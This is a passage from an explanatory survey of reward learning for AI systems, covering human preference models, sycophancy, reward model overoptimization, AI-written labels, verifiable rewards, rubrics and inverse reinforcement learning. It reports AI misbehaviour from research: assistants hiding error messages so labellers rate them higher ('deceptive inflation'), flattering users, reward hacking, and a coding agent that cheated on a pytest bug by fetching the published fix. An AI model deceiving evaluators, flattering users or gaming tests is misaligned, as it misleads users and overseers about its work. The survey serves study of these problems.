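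A Boltzmann-rational driver also went to s1 71% of the time. The two figures match because, when two clips show different actions in the same place, the difference in regret is the difference in value that governs such a driver's choices. A person who judges by regret therefore reveals only what that driver's behaviour would reveal, and the advantages of asking her disappear. R1 and R2 become indistinguishable again. So do the two banks of the river, because nobody chooses where the ferry lands and neither landing involves regret.

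To find out how people do judge, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep and usually paid a dollar or two for each square of road. The researchers kept 1,812 preferences from the 50 people who showed that they had understood the game. Since the participants had learned the true reward, the team could check which model of judgement predicted their choices better:

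| Model of the person | Average loss | Probability given to a typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward in the clip | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. With enough data, both led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model did so more often when datasets were small. The study used one simple game whose rules the researchers had taught the participants, so it is weak evidence about how labellers compare two essays.

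### Why the wrong model of judgement often works

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), shows that when people judge by regret, the standard method learns an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). For the driver under R1, this is −0.9 for staying at s0, −1 for staying at s1 and 0 for each move towards the goal. These numbers are R1 with potential shaping, where the potential of each state is its value, so the best policy stays the same. Using them as the reward also makes learning easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

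A real reward model only approximates these numbers, and the errors can add up around a loop. If some loop has a positive total, a machine that does not discount later rewards can circle it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the machine will always finish, even when the task requires it to continue. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better.

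The mistake does even less harm with language models. RLHF usually treats a whole reply as one action and looks for the reply with the highest score, which gives the same result whether the score stands for a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people poorly. They add that this is not a reason to trust the method, because a bias towards ending or prolonging a task often remains.

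A person who judges by regret must also know the best continuation. If she wrongly believes s1 is a dead end, she sees no reason to prefer "go" to "stay", and the reward model learns her mistake as if it were a preference. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true when those people have less expertise.

Using the more accurate model would bring back much of the computation that IRL requires. Regret depends on V*, and V* depends on the reward, so the program would have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues avoided this on their grids by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them to approximate optimal play. They describe doing the same for language models as a research challenge. We also couldn't tell from the comparisons alone which model of judgement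 is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to what people say as well as to what they do.

### Labellers who want different things

Some errors can't be traced to any individual labeller. A reward model gives each response one score, although the people who judged it may have wanted different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a labeller's answer but does not reach the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, her mood or the instructions she was following.

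They imagine a company whose chatbot advises school pupils on applying to university. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and would gain 1 point from seeing something else, while the other 20% would lose 10 points. Replacing the information changes the average user's outcome by

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points.

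But four in five users prefer another option, so the reward model scores it ln 4 ≈ 1.39 points higher. Comparisons record how many people prefer each option, but not how much each of them cares. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose each option, but here that frequency reflects the mix of users.

With more than two options, how the reward model ranks any two responses also depends on which others people compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the alternatives. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore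 ranks B first even though a majority prefers A to B, whereas it would have ranked A first if C had not been included.

This gives labellers the same reason to lie that voters sometimes have. If the 60% who like A best claim to rank the responses A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. A few contractors working through random pairs are unlikely to try this, but organised users who rate a public chatbot might.

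Asking people for numerical scores would avoid the problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on those scores recovers the average value, which would keep the grant information. But Ziegler and colleagues had given up on scores because workers used the scale differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful reply and others had avoided harmful ones. The method detected this conflict in the pooled data without information about which goal applied to each comparison. It also helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer, since many of these set helpfulness against harmlessness. Marking down responses whose possible scores varied widely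 made the method favour jailbroken answers far less often. The method can show a developer that people disagree, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Before running their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the reward's penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. People watching a video cannot see torque, so their choices could not have taught the reward model to penalise it. Removing the penalty did no harm on a simulated robot, but an AI agent's work can have important effects that labellers cannot see.

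Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error −3, and a failure with a hidden error −4, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A labeller who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so she values the log at

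0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−4) = 3.2 points.

Hiding the error makes the true outcome 1 point worse and raises the learned reward by 6.2 points. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Training that favours whatever labellers rate highly is enough to produce it, without any intention to deceive.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A successful assistant gets only 3.2 points for work worth 5. If it adds a long log that proves its success but takes up 1 point's worth of the user's time, the labeller will value the result at 4. Training therefore favours the long log, although the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*.

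They proved that at least one of these faults must appear whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the best one, provided that the same events always look the same to the labeller. The result holds even if she chooses between apparent values exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The reason is almost bookkeeping. Let J be the true average value of a policy, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the average amounts by which labellers overestimate and underestimate it. Its apparent value is

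J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If a policy looks at least as good as the best one but has a lower J, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the best policy. It has made up the difference either by looking better than it is or by giving up some J to avoid looking worse than it is.

Lang and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which RLHF produced deceptive behaviour because evaluators saw too little or had too little time. They also mention a 2017 case in which people misread the movement of a simulated robot hand.

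The gap would vanish on average if labellers knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors and reasoned perfectly about it, but nobody does. A more practical idea is to build the labeller's beliefs into the learning algorithm, which improved results in small experiments. But this requires knowing what those beliefs are, and some ambiguity can remain even then. For example, the labeller's view of the clean log fixes only the weighted average of two outcomes, at 3.2 points. Values of 5 for a success and −4 for a hidden failure fit that average, but so do values of 3 and 4, which would make hiding a failure better than succeeding. Other comparisons remove this ambiguity in some settings, but in others the ambiguity allows arbitrarily bad policies. Labellers could also question the AI system about what it knows, but Lang and colleagues say that how to do this reliably is an unsolved problem.

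### Flattery

A labeller can also see everything relevant and still prefer the worse response because it agrees with her. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five leading AI assistants of the time consistently told users what they seemed to want to hear. In the comparisons used to train such systems, a response's agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of whether people chose it. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

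Even a slight bias toward agreement in labellers' comparisons can have a large effect after training. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the reward model adds ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points for agreement. A labeller would hardly notice this tendency, but the policy can gain those points in every conversation where agreeing doesn't lower its reward in other ways.

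In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Collecting more such ratings would not have revealed the fault, because users' approval was part of what caused it.

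### Training against the reward model's errors

Reinforcement learning makes errors in a reward model matter more, because it searches for responses that score well. A response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose response quality and scoring errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Then a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better than average. Selecting harder for high scores would still improve quality, but only half as much as it raises scores. Quality can fall only if the errors are larger among the unusual responses that training eventually finds.

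That seems to be what happens. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its answers, then trained policies against those and tracked what the large model thought of the results. Its score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

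true score = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants that here describe the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not produce a better policy at the same distance. The judge was itself a neural network, so the experiment does not show where real people's opinions would have turned.

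DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that output quality also rose and then fell with DPO and related methods, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the comparisons.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves, as Christiano and Bai and their colleagues did, corrects the reward model's errors where the current policy would exploit them. But the resulting reward model may work only for that policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by freezing reward models and training new policies on them from scratch. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons.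 With more training, the original policy did better but the new ones did worse. They suspect that most of the comparisons then showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements every new policy starts with.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this fault has learned a policy rather than a reward. Researchers wanted IRL to produce a reward that other agents could use in other environments, and a reward model trained on comparisons does not automatically provide one. However, the experiments used synthetic answers and simple tasks, and extra practice had no clear effect in a grid world.

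Averaging several reward models can help. In another of the team's tests, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Single reward models sometimes gave high scores to places in the other room, which the original policy had seldom visited. Many new policies went there and earned almost nothing. When the team averaged five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the models made different mistakes about the unfamiliar room and these partly cancelled out. Averaging works less well against flattery, since models trained on the same labellers' choices are likely to share the labellers' bias.

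## How much do current systems still rely on human comparisons?

Human comparisons are biased and slow to collect, so developers have looked for other sources of reward. Their technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe comparisons made by a model, automatic checks, written marking schemes, and reward models that generate reasoning before giving a score. In the open-weight projects whose reports describe rewards in detail, people now seem to supply few of the individual judgements used in training. But they still write many of the standards, choose many of the tests and provide labels for checking the automatic judges.

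### Letting a model make the comparisons

The most direct replacement for a human labeller is a language model that picks the better of two responses. This began in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judged responses by written principles, such as preferring the less harmful one. People then contribute their judgement mainly through a short list of principles that anyone can read and dispute, instead of through thousands of separate choices. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, point out that Anthropic's reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI comparisons, and that Anthropic's experiments did not compare the two kinds of label.

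Lee and colleagues, who worked at Google, ran that test. They asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write out its reasoning about two responses and then give each a probability of being better. The order of the responses can affect a model's verdict, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then trained a policy against each. Finally, human evaluators compared the policies with each other and with a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

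| How often evaluators preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels to SFT alone | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels to SFT alone | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels to human labels | 50% | 52% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. AI labels did better on a third task, where evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless when the policy had trained on AI labels, 76% when it had trained on human ones and 64% after SFT alone. The human labels for that task came from Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, so noisy labels may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

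These were small policies doing short tasks, and two policies that people like equally can still make different mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show that AI labels avoid human biases, since people who like flattery would favor it in either policy.

Lee and colleagues also tried training a policy without a reward model. The judge scored each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If it gave 7 and 8 equal probability, for example, the response scored 7.5 before rescaling. The judge could assess new kinds of response without being retrained, whereas a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes. Evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained this way 60% of the time over those from a policy trained through a reward model with a judge of the same size.

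By 2025, developers were using AI comparisons in large systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The company kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained a separate safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The description of that dataset does not state whether people or a model applied the labels.

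*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, goes further in reusing earlier work. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, but its reinforcement learning doesn't use the human choices. Instead, an existing open reward model scores all the responses. *Rufus-Air* still calls this stage RLHF, so the name alone doesn't show that anyone collected new human feedback.

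### Rewards from automatic checks

DeepSeek-R1 marked a turning point because part of its training used no reward model. Instead, a program compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code against test cases. Rewards computed by a fixed check like this are called *verifiable rewards*. Another reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between set markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

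DeepSeek first tried this on a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Advocates of IRL had hoped that a learned reward would let a machine outperform its teacher. Here a simple check of the answers made that possible without a model of anyone's preferences, because a correct answer earns the reward even if no demonstrator could have found it.

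The training algorithm samples 16 answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all wrong, they provide no signal.

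DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs. Even for ordinary conversation, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with this reward could lead to *reward hacking*, where the model earns reward without doing the task well.

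Verifiable rewards still require people, but at an earlier point, to choose the problems, establish the correct answers and decide what a test should cover. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, lists expert annotations among the sources for its mathematics and science problems, and human-written tests among the sources for its programming tasks.

Tests can also be wrong. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a process for finding faulty ones. An AI agent attempts each programming task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts and decides which ones meet the specification. The tests may be too lenient if they pass an attempt that the second agent considers wrong, or too strict if they fail one it considers right. If a task has a reference solution, its tests must also give consistent results across eight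 runs.

A test is a hand-written reward, and even an accurate one can reward the wrong behaviour if its designer leaves something out. For example, Xiaomi asked an agent to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing software. The agent installed a newer version and looked for the published fix. Xiaomi then restricted network access, removed later versions from the project's history, and used another agent to search for remaining loopholes. It also set the reward to zero when an audit confirmed that an agent had cheated.

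### One medical answer, scored three ways

Few medical conversations have a single correct answer that a program can check. For such open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge applies to each response. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the list using a reference answer. The model labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight.

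Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks which painkiller he can use for a sore knee. Response A advises against ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin, and briefly suggests paracetamol. It doesn't mention that taking paracetamol regularly can strengthen warfarin's effect, so he may need an extra blood test. Response B is longer and friendlier, but says ibuprofen is fine for a few days if taken with food.

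If 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. Labellers' choices can reflect tone, clarity and anything else they notice, without anyone listing these qualities in advance. But the difference in score doesn't show why they preferred A, or whether A is safe. For example, labellers who don't know that two drugs interact may choose a less safe answer because it sounds kinder.

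A rubric might award points like this:

| Criterion | Category | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | Essential | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains the bleeding risk | Important | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions blood tests with regular paracetamol | Important | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not recommend aspirin or naproxen | Pitfall | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is brief | Optional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 11 | 2 |

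This shows exactly what A left out, but it misses any fault that isn't on the list, such as failing to ask about liver disease, which affects whether paracetamol is suitable. The weights can also mislead, since a response that recommended ibuprofen but satisfied the other four criteria would still score 9 out of 14. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* define an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response, but adding up the points doesn't enforce that.

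To use a verifier, someone would first have to turn the question into one with a fixed answer, such as which of ibuprofen, naproxen and paracetamol is the safest choice. A program could then give response A one point and response B none. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it would give full marks to a response that recommended paracetamol at a dangerous dose.

All three methods depend on human judgement. Labellers choose between answers in the comparison, people set the criteria and their weights in the rubric, and people decide that the verifier should check only whether an answer names the right drug.

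### Rubrics in large systems

Xiaomi breaks professional tasks, such as preparing a document from a company's files, into criteria that a response either meets or fails. Programs check definite facts, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges more open-ended content. Xiaomi repeats these judgements and tries different judges, because disagreement can reveal an ambiguous criterion. It also creates responses that look correct but don't solve the task, to test whether the criteria would rule them out.

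Comparisons are still useful for judging visual design, because people can recognise an attractive website more easily than they can write rules for one. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using rubrics for basic requirements, such as a page that works and follows the instructions. A model grader then compares the finished designs for the same request and rewards the clearly better ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses a similar combination for creative writing and open-ended questions. The model produces several responses, then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general values Moonshot wants the assistant to have, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The model can weigh most of the criteria against its own judgement, so two models given the same rubric might rank the responses differently.

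*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without fixed answers, but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. A criterion such as "explains the bleeding risk" doesn't specify whether a vague warning is enough. In the medical example, a judge that accepted a vague warning would give 3 points to a response that left the patient no better informed.

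### Judges that reason first

A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before it gives its verdict, so it can work through a calculation or compare the response with each criterion. Developers can train this reasoning with reinforcement learning too, by rewarding correct verdicts.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has stopped using conventional reward models in post-training. It still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, a generative reward model judges responses using rubrics, and the same network learns both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The passage doesn't say how many annotations were used or include an experiment that isolates their effect.

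Using one network to generate and judge responses lets the judge benefit from improvements in the model's reasoning, but it also gives the judge the model's gaps in knowledge. If the model hasn't learned about a drug interaction, it can't warn a patient about it or mark down a response that omits it. Moonshot tries to keep Kimi K2's judgement reliable by continually training the judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, expecting the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks. That seems plausible for factual accuracy, but it is less clear why practice at checking equations would improve judgements of poetry.

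DeepSeek-V4's final stage uses no reward at all. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. The student minimises

Σ wᵢ × KL(student, specialist i),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist. This is imitation again, with models as the demonstrators. Because the student practises on its own text, it gets guidance in the situations that its own mistakes create, which ordinary copying doesn't provide.

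### What developers disclose

The reports show how the sources of reward differ between systems:

| Report | Tasks with a definite check | Open-ended tasks | Human judgement in open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Correct answers and test cases | Reward models, with AI comparisons for helpfulness | Safety guidelines |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Correct answers, tests and rules | The model compares its own responses using rubrics | Preference datasets for the judge's initial training; some rubrics |
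| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | A generative reward model with rubrics | A small set of annotations |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Tests, matching rules and image similarity | Rubrics, and comparisons within a group | Real files and common professional tasks as starting points |

None of these descriptions gives enough information to calculate what share of the reward depends on human comparisons. Moonshot used public and in-house preference datasets to prepare Kimi K2's judge, but its account of that step doesn't include how many of the comparisons came from people. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* model card lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

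All three developers are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, so their reports can't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. OpenAI, at least, still used people's ratings in 2025, in the update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

### How well do automatic judges predict people's choices?

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of responses with known preferences and counting how often it picks the preferred one. *Open Rubric System* (2026) introduces a judge that writes new criteria for each pair, based on how the two responses differ, and compares the responses on each criterion. Without special training, the judge averaged 89.4 on four such benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best open reward model that outputs a single score.

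The average of 89.4 is well above the roughly 70% that InstructGPT's reward models achieved with new labellers, but the two figures come from different pairs. By the earlier estimate, InstructGPT's labellers each picked the better response only about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match only about 84% of their choices. The higher average therefore suggests that the benchmarks contain clearer cases, or more reliable labels, than the comparisons developers collect from ordinary use.

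A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might correctly prefer response A in the medical example because A is shorter, and then fail on the next pair, where the safer response is longer. To catch this, *EnGRICH* (2026) compares a model's critiques with critiques written by people. It counts a critique as unreliable if its agreement with the main arguments of the human critique is 0.5 or less, even when the final choice is correct. The method learns evaluation criteria from a limited set of human critiques and applies them to examples labeled only with the preferred response. People who write critiques provide more information per example than people who only compare responses, because they explain their choices.

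High scores from an automatic judge are weaker evidence when the same judge supplied the reward. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five rubrics for each question, and a second scores the responses during training. The second model also judges the trained policy on four benchmarks. If it overrates confident answers, the policy can learn to sound confident and raise both its reward and its benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to judge the final policies.

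### What human comparisons are still needed for

The scale of current training is the best argument that human comparisons are losing their role. In each step of its reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trains on 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts, which average more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. People could judge some of the finished products without reading every word, but they could not follow that much work in detail. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, of which 12.7%, or about $330,000, went to grading. Verifiable rewards and AI judges make this amount of feedback possible. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for short texts, replacing human labels need not make the responses worse.

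Many of the new methods still use preference labels to evaluate the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting which response the label marks as better. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, then revises or discards any that fail to reproduce the original preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) derives rubrics for research reports from people's preferences. In methods like these, the rubric is a readable summary of the comparisons, so it can repeat the labellers' errors. For example, if labellers prefer flattery, a rubric that rewards flattery will match their labels and be judged accurate.

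*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off that keeps both kinds of reward in use. Reward models trained on preferences apply to almost any task, but they need labels and can be hard to interpret. Verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check. Sun and van der Schaar also note that most tasks lack the rule-based rewards available for mathematics and code.

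The use of human comparisons has declined much more as a direct source of reward than as a standard for judging open-ended work. A developer needs far fewer of them to check a judge than to train a policy, which fits DeepSeek's claim that a small set of annotations was enough. But those few labels have a large influence, because a bias in the judge that they fail to reveal can affect every response it scores.

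## Where is inverse reinforcement learning still used, and could it return?

IRL has worked best for predicting the routes people take, the problem Ziebart and colleagues studied in Pittsburgh. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied it to a road network more than 600 times larger than the one in the Pittsburgh taxi study. They believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Google used the learned rewards to answer requests for directions.

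### Routes for the whole world

The network has 200 million states, and the training data consisted of 110 million trips by people using the app to navigate. The team left out trips with loops, poor satellite positioning or unusual length.

Google had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of copying drivers, since the same reward works for every destination. Google can calculate and store in advance the reward for each move from one road segment to the next. When someone asks for directions, a standard route-finding program uses these stored rewards to search for the best path.

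The difficulty was the inner loop, because the maximum entropy method considers every route to the driver's destination, which is slow on a large map. Finding only the best route is fast, but assuming that drivers always take it works poorly on real, noisy trips. Barnes and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their method considers all the choices a driver might make for the first H moves away from her path, then assumes she takes the best route. With H = 10, it was slightly more accurate than the full maximum entropy method and trained 70% faster. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many nearby options and planning the rest of the trip only roughly. Simplifying the map made training 2.7 times faster, but the worldwide model still took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

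The team compared the learned reward with a hand-tuned rule that picks the fastest route after adding penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the rule's route matched the driver's exactly on 42.8% of trips, and the learned reward's route did so on 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team could test only in a smaller set of cities, the exact-match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of about 24%.

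The driving results from those cities show where the improvement came from:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned rule | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| A separate learned number for every road segment | 49.3% |
| The same, plus a neural network | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement required the 360 million separate numbers for road segments worldwide, which often correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned rule penalized the road and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, but the learned reward cancelled the penalty. IRL doesn't show whether drivers like a road or the map is wrong about it, but planning a route doesn't require that distinction.

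Matching past trips also tests prediction and doesn't show whether drivers would have been happier with another route. Some drivers were presumably following the app's own suggestions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their reward will include things that don't reflect what users want, because no filter removes every poor route.

### What the working cases have in common

Google had millions of competent demonstrators, a narrow task and a detailed map, and each removed a longstanding obstacle to inverse reinforcement learning. Drivers usually choose reasonable routes, so a simple model of their mistakes is good enough. The map shows where every turn leads, so a fast planner can do most of the inner loop's computation. Google also uses the reward on the same roads where it was learned, so it matters little that other rewards could explain the same driving. When the team tried each region's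 reward in other regions, accuracy fell.

A robot that can practise can learn from fewer demonstrations. Finn and colleagues' robot learned to put a plate in a rack from 25 to 30 demonstrations, and anyone could see whether the plate was in the right place. A driving program can practise in a simulator, where its mistakes do no harm. Research in both fields continues, including Villin and colleagues' 2026 work on choosing the environments in which to request demonstrations, but nothing published in either field matches the scale of the Google study.

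Language models meet only some of these conditions. Example answers are plentiful and the effect of adding a token is known exactly, but people ask for almost anything, and errors in a long answer can be hard to see. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can learn from the same examples with relatively little compute, so IRL is worth using only if it learns something that SFT misses.

### Two ways to differ from the expert

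Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, explain what IRL might add by comparing two measures of the distance between a model and an expert. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the expert answers prompt x with y, and π(y|x) the probability that the model does. The *forward* Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / π(y|x)],

and the *reverse* divergence is

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / p(y|x)].

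The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the model matches the expert exactly, but they penalise different errors. The forward divergence averages over the expert's answers, so it is large if the model rarely gives an answer that the expert often gives. The reverse divergence averages over the model's answers, so it is large if the model often gives an answer that the expert almost never would.

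Suppose an expert gives a good short answer half the time, a good long answer nearly half the time, and nonsense once in a thousand answers. Two imperfect models compare as follows:

| | Short | Long | Nonsense | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.29 | 0.60 |

The broad model scores better on the forward divergence, although a fifth of its answers are nonsense. The narrow model almost never writes a long answer, but it is as reliable as the expert and scores better on the reverse divergence.

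SFT minimises the forward divergence. The expert's own probabilities don't depend on the model, so the only way to reduce the divergence is to make the expert's answers more probable. The reverse divergence is harder to minimise, because it requires the expert's probability for answers that the model wrote, and nobody knows these. Adversarial IRL estimates them with a classifier. If D is the probability that an answer came from the expert, the best possible classifier gives

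D = p / (p + π), so log D − log(1 − D) = log (p/π).

Training a policy with this quantity as its reward reduces the reverse divergence. GAIL uses a related measure that is symmetric in the two distributions.

The choice of divergence matters less as the model gets better at matching the expert. Neither divergence shows which of the expert's answers were mistakes, because both are smallest when the model copies every answer, including the wrong ones.

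### Inverse reinforcement learning at nearly the cost of fine-tuning

Adversarial training needs fresh samples and can be unstable. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids both problems with a method that learns from the recorded examples alone. For each token a that follows a text s and produces a longer text s′, it minimises

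−log π(a|s) + λ [v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′)]².

The first term is ordinary SFT. In the second term, v is the estimated value of a text, and the expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the policy implies for adding that token. The method therefore penalises extreme rewards. λ sets how strongly it does so, and with λ = 0 the method is the same as SFT.

On a model with about 3 billion parameters, one IRL training update took 1,355 milliseconds, compared with 1,031 for SFT. Generating fresh samples would have added about 1,800 milliseconds. So the earlier estimate that an adversarial method needs ten times as much computation doesn't apply to every form of IRL.

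Wulfmeier and colleagues found small improvements over SFT in summarising, translation and school mathematics, and larger ones in the variety of the answers. Adding fresh samples increased variety further but hardly improved accuracy. They suggest this is because a language model can only add text. It cannot delete a wrong sentence the way a driver can return to the route after a wrong turn, so practising on its own mistakes teaches it less about recovering from them.

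IRL doesn't have to reduce variety. The reverse divergence can favour a narrow model, but this method uses a different divergence, and variety increased. The team also tried GAIL. On one family of models, it worked only when they started from a model that had already been through SFT, and on another it was very hard to keep stable.

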